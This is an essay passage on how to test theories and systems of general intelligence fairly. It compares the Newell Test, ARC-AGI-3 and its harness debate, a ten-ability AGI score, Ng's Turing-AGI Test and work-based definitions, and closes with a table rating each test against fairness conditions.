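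Critics can also protect their view by demanding something new each time a machine succeeds. A commenter on the critical rationalist post complained about this after one of the post's defenders demanded results in a long list of unrelated fields. He predicted that if a machine made discoveries in several sciences, they would say that these were all science and ask it to run a nail salon. A critic who names world hunger should say whether she would accept a theory whose machine ended it or would then ask about war. If she thinks AGI theories leave out something needed to end hunger, she should say what it is and name a smaller problem that their machines will fail to solve without it.

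## Which tests of general intelligence are fair

World hunger is a poor test of a theory of general intelligence, but theorists shouldn't be able to reject every test that their critics suggest. A test is fair if its result depends on whether the theory's claim is true, and not on things the claim never covered. A driving test is unfair if the car has no brakes, because good drivers will fail, or if it takes place in an empty car park, because people who couldn't cope with traffic will pass.

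For the claim that a system is generally intelligent, this gives five conditions:

1. The test should match the claim. If a theorist says that her machine learns quickly, we should measure how quickly it learns, not what it knows on its first day.
2. The builders shouldn't know the tasks in advance. Otherwise they can solve the tasks themselves and store the answers.
3. The test should allow for what the system already knows and how much it has practised.
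4. A narrow system should fail. If a program built for one purpose can pass, passing is no evidence of generality.
5. A sound system should be able to pass with ordinary means, such as a computer, a reasonable amount of time and the information that a person would get.

The easiest way to make narrow systems fail is to set a test that every system fails. Requiring a machine to end hunger is such a test, and so is Vota's Kozma Test on poverty. Both are severe, but a generally intelligent machine would probably fail them too.

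### Performance and competence

A system can also fail a much easier test even if it has the ability the test is meant to detect. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies an old distinction from linguistics to this problem. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". If she can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because she never learned the language, she lacks the competence as well.

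One of his examples involves images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that image-recognition programs confidently label as familiar objects. The programs label one image a crossword puzzle, where you might see vertical bars with black, white and grey segments. This comparison, which seemed to show that the programs see nothing like what we see, was unequal. People could describe the image in any words, while the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

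A theorist could abuse this distinction by blaming every failure on performance. Firestone proposes removing the obstacle and testing again. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more likely that he lacked the competence. Similarly, if a theorist says that her machine failed to reduce hunger in a district because it had no budget, we can give it one and test it again.

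People can also make a comparison unfair by exaggerating what humans can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", a term that the philosopher Cameron Buckner introduced in 2013. No human has ended hunger, so a critic who expects an AGI to do it because "we" could may be making this mistake.

We can't simply give machines the tests that we give people. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that when a person performs a sophisticated task, we can reasonably assume she can do many others, but we can't assume this about a machine. A short exam may therefore be enough to judge a person's general ability but not a machine's.

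### Tests for theories

Allen Newell, one of the inventors of GPS, later complained that psychologists had become too absorbed in specific issues and lost sight of the mind as a whole. He thought one theory should cover many kinds of task, and he published a list of thirteen criteria for such a theory in 1980 and again in 1990. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere reduced these to twelve, suggested how to grade a theory on each, and called the result the Newell Test. They used it to grade their own theory, ACT-R, and classical connectionism, which explains thought by networks of simple units that learn by adjusting their connections.

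| What the theory should account for | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Doing almost any kind of task | Mixed | Better |
| Working as fast as people do | Worse | Best |
| Acting in ways that serve one's needs | Better | Better |
| Using a vast amount of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Coping with errors and surprises | Mixed | Better |
| Combining different kinds of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
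| Language | Better | Worse |
| Self-awareness | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Better | Better |
| Development from childhood | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Worst | Worst |
| How the brain does it | Best | Worse |

Each theory got one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", so we can't find a winner by adding up the grades. They are more useful for showing each theory's supporters what to work on next.

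The Newell Test supports one of the critic's points, that a theory of intelligence should describe something that would work. A theory of memory that correctly predicts how many words people will remember from a list is still wrong if it implies that nobody could follow a story. But the test requires only things that ordinary people do. To grade a theory on language, for instance, Anderson and Lebiere suggested having a program based on it read a passage and answer questions. To test how programs handle surprises, they suggested putting them into environments that the researchers don't control, and mentioned a program that had played the part of pilots in a military simulation with 5,000 participants.

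The test's main weakness is that some of its criteria are hard to grade. There is so little evidence about how human thought evolved that Anderson and Lebiere could only ask whether a theory was relevant to that question. Also, the last three criteria apply only to theories of the *human* mind. It would be unfair to mark AIXI down for not covering childhood or the brain, because nobody proposed it as a theory of either.

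Wang (2010), in *The Evaluation of AGI Systems*, proposes a method that suits AGI theories better. He would compare systems with human intelligence and also analyse the assumptions and implications of the models behind them. A machine that had stored the answers to every question in an exam would do well in the comparison, but the analysis would show that it had no way to deal with a new question. The comparison is still needed because a theorist could otherwise satisfy us without ever producing a result.

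People disagree about which assumptions are acceptable. AIXI, for example, assumes unlimited computing power. Wang thinks coping with limited resources is part of intelligence, so he has reason to count this against AIXI. A defender of AIXI could reply that physicists learn a lot from frictionless surfaces, which don't exist either. Wang's method makes such disagreements explicit but doesn't settle them.

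### Subjects that nobody announced

When a theorist claims that a particular machine is general, we can test the machine directly. An examiner can stop its builders from preparing for the test by keeping the subjects secret and drawing them from a long list only after the builders hand over the finished machine. The machine might have to schedule ships in a port, grade timber and play a newly invented card game.

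The examiner needs to draw quite a few subjects from the list. A machine that can cope with 80 per cent of the list has a 51 per cent chance (0.8^3) of passing a test on three subjects. The chance falls to about 11 per cent with ten subjects and about 1 per cent with twenty.

The main weakness is that whoever writes the list decides what "general" means. If the list contained only office work, a machine could pass without being able to do anything else. Keeping a subject secret also doesn't make it new to the machine. A language model's training data probably covers timber grading, so the examiner would have to measure how much the model improves with practice, or use more subjects like the card game.

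### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, also devised ARC-AGI, the best-known attempt to test machines on tasks that are new to them. In its first two versions, each puzzle consists of pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to another grid. The best models have nearly mastered these puzzles. According to *Results*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5 per cent on the first version and 95.8 per cent on the second in November 2026.

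The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of hundreds of small games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The system sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of actions, and has to find out by trial and error what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and rely only on the kind of basic assumptions about the world that Chollet thinks people are born with (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

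The score also reflects how much experience the system needed. It compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with a human baseline, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. A system scores 100 per cent if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline.

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best verified score was 0.51 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78 per cent in July, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 per cent in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent in November.

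The two Astra scores depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the second.

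OpenAI had raised this problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. When GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning, it finished all six levels. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup ensures fair comparisons.

We think both are right, but about different claims. If you made a person forget her train of thought after every move and left her only her notes, you would learn little about whether she could normally pick up a new game. Likewise, a test of whether a *system* can pick up a new game is fairer if the system can use its normal memory. The standard harness is better for comparing *models*, and the choice of harness can change their order. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable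 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2 per cent to 70.3 with the standard harness, but Astra leads by 100 per cent to 97.7 with the developers' own features.

The human baseline is also a little harder to beat than it sounds. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but not that each person solved them all. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everybody who got stuck. For the second version, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people tried each puzzle and at least two solved it, so on some puzzles most people may have failed. Even so, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

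Narrow systems can solve some of the puzzles in tests of general intelligence. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that Vakde trained from scratch on ARC puzzles in an hour and a half. It scored 44 per cent on the first version of the test but only 7 per cent on the second. A score of 44 per cent on the first version is therefore weak evidence of generality. In the foundation's 2026 contest, another small model scored 35.69 per cent on the second version, while the winner scored 91.25 per cent.

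The more successful entries are harder to classify as narrow or general. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. It uses short series of actions to test guesses about a game, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. People designed this procedure for the contest, but the system also contains a large language model, so it is much less narrow than a chess program.

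The main weakness of ARC-AGI-3 is that its games, as ARC Prize acknowledges, are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world. If you repeat an action in the same position, you get the same result, and there is always a way to win. A machine that reduces food prices in one district can't count on the same policy working in the next, and people may disagree about whether the result is a success. A perfect score is good evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar games, but weaker evidence that it can learn to deal with problems like hunger.

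### A score for ten abilities

Other researchers start from the abilities that psychologists measure in people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard for AGI and turns that standard into a score based on ten broad abilities. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how people's results on different tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent counts as AGI.

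| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is several generations behind GPT-6.2, so its score of 57 per cent does not show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

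This is a suitable test of the claim that a machine has a well-educated adult's range of abilities. A chess program would fail almost all of it, but ordinary people can do most of the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so an examiner can write new ones that the builders haven't seen. But two examiners may choose different questions and arrive at different totals.

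The total can also hide a serious gap. A system that was perfect at everything except storing long-term memories would score 90 per cent, but it would be a poor adviser on a year-long famine because it couldn't remember one day's work the next. The individual scores are therefore more informative, and Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise how uneven they are.

We think the main weakness is that the ten abilities come from studies of people. Someone who can repeat a list of words backwards can probably hold other things in mind too, so psychologists can use that task to measure a broader ability. The same inference may not be reliable for machines, since Hernández-Orallo didn't find the human pattern of correlations in simple artificial agents.

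### Tests based on work

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes testing machines as if they were remote workers. In his Turing-AGI Test, the subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-calling software. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. The work might begin with training as a call-centre operator and continue with real calls and regular feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

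Ng's proposal meets most of our conditions. The builders can't prepare for the particular job, the machine gets training, and a skilled person could pass with the same equipment. A judge could even base the test on hunger without asking for anything impossible. She could give the machine old market reports, train it for two days in planning food deliveries, and compare its plans with those of an experienced aid worker.

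The main weakness is that one job is a small sample. A program built for call centres might pass if the judge happened to choose a call centre, so she would need to set several very different jobs. Ng proposed the idea at the start of 2026, without any results. He thought it would be good if every system failed, because this would reduce the hype about AGI.

OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by work, but doesn't specify a test. To test whether machines outperform humans at most economically valuable work, someone would have to decide how to measure "most". Suppose office work accounts for 60 per cent of a country's wages but only 40 per cent of its working hours. A machine that outperformed people at all office work and nothing else would meet the definition if we counted wages but not if we counted hours.

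The charter also refers to "systems", in the plural. A thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one job, might together outperform us at most valuable work without any of them being general. But a very general machine might do little paid work because the law requires a human signature or customers prefer people. Judging it by its share of the economy would confuse its performance with its competence. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by measuring cognitive abilities, and say that their score doesn't directly predict how far AI will automate the economy.

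A definition based on economic value fits the critic's concern about hunger particularly badly. As Sen explained, people can starve because they have nothing to exchange for food. Work that feeds them may have a low market value, even if it does a lot of good. A machine could therefore outperform us at most paid work without helping people who can't afford food.

### How a machine passed

A critic may still doubt that a machine is intelligent after it passes one of these tests, because the result doesn't show how the machine achieved it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. It could pass Turing's conversational test by looking up its replies, but Block thought it would have no intelligence.

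Nobody could build Block's machine, because there are too many possible conversations. But a milder version of the problem is common. If a developer trains a model on thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3, the model may do well on the test because it has practised, even though each game in the test is new. We can't tell from the score alone how much the practice helped.

Sometimes people do part of the thinking. Zeng and colleagues wrote a harness that has a model express a game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent in the official evaluation and 95.35 per cent with this harness. The models worked out each game's rules, but people devised the method. When a first attempt at a game scored below 80, they also reran the game with a different model or setting and kept the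 better score, whereas the people who provided the baseline were playing each game for the first time.

We can learn more from the record of each attempt. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays together with the models' written reasoning. Both models scored below 1 per cent, and one common failure was to understand the effect of an action but misunderstand the game as a whole. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, recorded positions, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. We would expect such notes from a system that was working out the game, though a model's notes may leave out some of what determined its moves.

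Another method is to compare mistakes. Suppose a person and a machine each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both would be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4, so their results would match on about 68. If they match on 90, the same questions are probably hard for both, which suggests that they work in similar ways. This comparison is useful for testing a theory of human thought such as ACT-R, but it matters less for AGI, since a machine could be general without making our mistakes.

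Doubt about how a machine passed a test is a good reason to examine the result more closely, but not to ignore it. We don't know exactly how people solve puzzles either. If a machine keeps succeeding at tasks its builders couldn't have foreseen, it is very unlikely to be relying on stored answers.

### Moving the goalposts

People who build AI often complain that critics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost", because the criteria shift as specialised systems master tasks that people once thought required human intellect. If critics always change the test, no machine can ever count as intelligent, and their position is as empty as they say the theorists' position is.

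Critics reply that a solved test may have been a poor one. Sometimes they are clearly right. Deep Blue played chess well but could do nothing else, although people once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence. Ng gives another example, the Loebner Prize, a competition that put Turing's test into practice. Programs fooled the judges more often if they imitated human typing errors, which have little to do with intelligence.

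In both cases, critics can describe what was wrong with the test without mentioning that a machine passed it. A narrow program can play chess, and typing errors aren't a sign of intelligence. We suggest using this criterion to tell an improved test from a moved goalpost. If the only fault a critic can name in the old test is that a machine passed it, she should accept the result.

ARC Prize has mostly met this standard. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that mastering the games would not prove AGI, and it can say what the games leave out. According to Faisal, it plans to release a fourth version in early 2027 that will test whether machines can invent new ideas as well as apply known ones. But it also expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, and it openly reports that GPT-6 Astra didn't need more. If machines also master the fourth version within months, it will be harder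 to argue that the tests are missing something important.

Promoters can also change the standard for AGI, by lowering it. Ng thinks the term should be kept for machines that can do all the intellectual work people can. He complains that businesses which expect to achieve AGI within a few quarters usually rely on a much lower standard. That misleads people, including students who avoid certain fields because they think AI will soon make those fields pointless.

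### Whether AGI has arrived

Jensen Huang claimed in March 2026 that AGI is already here, and the case for that claim has since become stronger. The best models learn unfamiliar games with fewer actions than most of the people who completed them, and can discuss almost any subject. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. We still consider a person generally intelligent if she can't drive or has a bad memory, so it seems unfair to demand that a machine have no weaknesses.

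ARC Prize nevertheless says that it is "not claiming" that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. In an earlier article by The Decoder, Chollet argued that if AGI is possible, a true AGI will eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, because ordinary people can. This makes success necessary for AGI, but doesn't show that it is sufficient. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 cover only some of those skills.

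Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. If generality comes in degrees, as we have argued, today's best models are very general compared with any earlier program, and someone who calls them AGI needn't be mistaken. If AGI must match a well-educated adult in all ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, a single serious gap rules a model out. Ng's standard would also require a model to match skilled people at jobs unfamiliar to it.

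Some of the disagreement is about facts, though, and tests can help with that. We can find out whether a model remembers next month what it learned today, or whether it can learn a job over several days without people correcting its approach. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers think leading models showed in 2026 that they could exhaustively work through open problems once somebody had formalised them. Someone who thinks AGI has arrived should therefore want to test these models on problems nobody has formalised, such as planning food supplies for a district where officials disagree about what they want.

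None of these definitions of AGI requires a machine to have ended hunger. The table shows how well each test meets the conditions for fairness.

| Test | Claim it suits | Tasks unknown in advance? | Allows for knowledge and practice? | Would a narrow system fail? | Could a sound system pass with ordinary means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newell Test | This theory explains the human mind | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly, but some criteria are hard to grade |
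| Wang's proposal | This AGI theory is sound | Depends on the tasks chosen | Yes, if the analysis covers them | Yes, if the analysis is good | Yes |
| Unannounced subjects | This system can cope with new subjects | Yes | Only if we measure improvement | Yes, with enough subjects | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | This system learns new games as efficiently as people | Yes, but the format is familiar | Partly | Probably, at the highest scores | Yes |
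| AGI score | This system has a well-educated adult's abilities | Yes, if examiners write new questions | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Turing-AGI Test | This system can learn remote work | Yes | Yes | Only if the judge sets several jobs | Yes |
| OpenAI's definition | These systems outperform people at most valuable work | No | No | A single one would, but many together might pass | Yes, unless we count only work it is allowed to do |
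| Ending world hunger | This system can end hunger | No | No | Almost certainly | No, it also needs money and authority |
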